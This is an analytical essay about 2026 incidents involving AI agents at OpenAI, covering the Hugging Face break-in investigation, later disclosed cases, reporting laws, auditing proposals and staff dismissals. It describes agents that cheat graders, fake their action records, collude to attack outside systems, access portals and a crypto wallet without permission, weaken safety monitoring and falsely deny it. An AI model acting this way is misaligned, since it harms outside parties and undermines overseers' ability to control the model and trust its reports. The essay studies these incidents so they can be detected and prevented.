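In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

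The investigators interviewed nine researchers. They could not retrieve data themselves and had to ask OpenAI for it. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording an agent's actions and written reasoning, and then about 200 more. When they reported that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board. They think the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

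About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test had asked each agent to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. In perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs, that flaw didn't allow a break-in, which the test's designers hadn't intended. Agents with impossible tasks soon worked out how to produce the proof without breaking in. They then reasoned that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's grader didn't check transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have passed by submitting the proof they already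 had.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to do so.

The investigators couldn't establish why training had produced agents like this, because that question wasn't among the seven they had agreed with OpenAI. The agreement also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. OpenAI says that during one training run, complicated forms of cheating became more common and earned rewards. It also thinks that training agents to work in teams led some to collaborate without permission. This explanation is plausible and resembles what happened with the goblins,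 but Wijk and colleagues didn't check it.

Checking it would probably have required access to the model that had done most of the damage, but OpenAI had encrypted that model after the break-in and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run any experiments on it, whereas the Comet investigators could at least test another aircraft of the same type.

The records had problems too. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. The investigators found only small trials, aimed at the automated grader rather than at people, but they couldn't rule out subtler fakes. The three of them had far too much text to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attackers ran on. It made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing.

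OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they point out in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that METR's work relies on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This concern affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by the report's conclusions.

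A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that no other industry would call a report like *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice for more data. Both are right. OpenAI cooperated more than it had to, but it could have stopped at any time, whereas Lord Cohen didn't need de Havilland's permission to publish his findings on the Comet.

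### The cases OpenAI published

OpenAI was slower to disclose some of its other incidents. Starting in mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about programming. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company knew about the edits but did not disclose them until outside researchers published the story. OpenAI said the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared" and admitted that it needed standards for deciding what to disclose. In September, researchers found that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

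A week later OpenAI published six cases and announced a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). By 16 October its list had grown to 19. Most of the incidents dated from May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them only months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

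In one case, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet nobody had given it. Both models had questioned in their reasoning whether they should. A missed failure can also make the next one more likely. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the model's answers correct, so the break-in may have earned a reward.

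On 18 June, an OpenAI model entered a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified the government 84 days later, on 10 September (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). The model reached non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any individual's records (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). The complaint is fair even if the harm was small, because the portal's owners couldn't check for damage or close the security gap until they knew about the access.

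On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News reported, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation, and it deserves some credit for publishing that.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now monitors the reasoning of all agents in training and testing whose models are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training models to stop, or ask for help, when a task is broken or impossible.

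These changes are good because they address slow detection and the agents' behaviour as well as the particular security holes. But it is unclear whether they will work, since the cases OpenAI couldn't explain involved agents weakening the monitoring itself.

There is much less evidence that other companies learned anything. Anthropic reported similar incidents in which agents got out of their test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* and CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. Neither article describes a company changing its training or safeguards because of a rival's findings. Companies may have done so without announcing it.

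OpenAI did tell the maker of the shared software about one of the flaws OpenAI's agents had used. Software companies have well-established ways of reporting such flaws, but nothing comparable for a finding such as "our agents cheat when we give them impossible tasks", which may be more useful to another AI developer.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* tries to collect such findings. It includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's safety reports and three from OpenAI. The difference probably reflects how much detail each company publishes more than how often its models misbehave. Companies shared two other incidents anonymously, so a competitor that wanted to learn more wouldn't know which company to ask.

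### Reporting laws and auditors

Some governments have made reporting compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, passed the same year, gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred. It was due to take effect in January 2027.

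Such deadlines would have done little to shorten the delays in 2026, because they run only from when the company learns of an incident. OpenAI disclosed several June incidents in October, and it didn't learn of three of them until August or September. California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether it qualified.

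The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under an accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

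In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, gives auditors more confidential information and covers the whole company rather than just its models. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to reach the top two levels in practice.

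Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to adjust their scope as problems emerge, and serious incidents to trigger new reviews. Wijk's team had unusually deep access to transcripts but could not adjust its scope in this way. Some of the proposal's many contributors work for METR and other organisations that assess AI models, and would gain if companies had to hire auditors. Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditing could become a formality, and propose a separate body to oversee the auditors.

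Auditors check whether a company's practices are sound, whereas an accident investigation board would start from a particular failure and work back to its causes. METR has proposed that companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, including how training produced the agents' motives. Ideally, independent researchers would run these investigations or at least review them. One of the LessWrong commenters wanted a neutral investigator with the kind of access the NTSB has to aviation accidents, and a law requiring such investigations for incidents above a certain severity.

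A board would need evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation and details of an agent's tools, and give investigators access to these and to the system. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk's team got the logs but not the main model.

### Three dismissals

Outside investigators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information.

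The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

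Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A company can reasonably keep some secrets even from an evaluator. But the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, whatever their reason. Wijk's team found the researchers it interviewed forthcoming, but the next team may find people less open. Walter Tye had no worry about being dismissed when he voiced his doubts at the Comet inquiry.

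### Do failures come early and small enough?

The Hugging Face case gives a lot of support to the view that developers will learn in time. Hugging Face locked the agents out, and OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. The agents left a detailed record of their actions and reasoning, which no crashed aircraft could provide, and OpenAI could run new monitoring software on that record to see what the software would have caught. Milder incidents also came before the break-in. The note about a missing file in May was a small example of the unauthorised cooperation that did so much damage in July.

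The warning didn't reach the people who needed it. The engineers' cycle works only if somebody notices a small failure, understands it and has the authority to stop work. This part of the story fits the systems view best, because neither a better test nor a theory of the model would have gotten the warning from one team to another.

Slow detection of failures does much more harm when developers replace models quickly. Suppose a company releases a model every four months and takes three months to discover a failure. It then has one month to find the cause and change the next model, whose training may be nearly finished. If it discovers the failure within a week, it has almost the whole four months. Investigations can be quick. Wijk's team published within a month of agreeing on the scope of its work with OpenAI, while Cohen's report on the Comet appeared about a year after the Elba crash.

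A capable model might also hide a failure. The agents at OpenAI rarely wrote about deceiving people, and they faked records mainly to fool a grader, which is somewhat reassuring. But the same technique could fool a person. OpenAI's published list includes only the incidents that somebody noticed, and many of them took months to find, so there are probably others.

Pessimists most fear a failure that leaves no second attempt. No number of recoverable failures can rule that out, because nobody would survive such a failure to record it. Recoverable failures can show whether milder versions tend to precede serious incidents, as they did in the Hugging Face case. A few dozen more cases like it, at several companies, would be a good reason to expect warnings in future, though less so for a model that had a reason to wait before misbehaving.

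The optimists' case could also grow stronger if companies started finding incidents within days, or if a known kind of misbehaviour became rarer in each new model, in ordinary use as well as in tests. Researchers could also train models to conceal something and see whether staff who haven't been told about it find it.

The pessimists' case would be stronger if a thorough search of the logs found no forerunner to a serious incident, if misbehaviour kept returning in new forms after each fix, or if a model hid its actions from people for months. It would also be a bad sign if outsiders kept finding incidents before the companies disclosed them, as happened with the German wiki.

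The latest of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's list, in which a model that was supposed to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports, happened on 6 October and was public within ten days. That speed seems to offer optimists only limited early encouragement, because a list from mid-October could include only those October incidents that the company found quickly. If it missed others that month, they would not be on the list yet.
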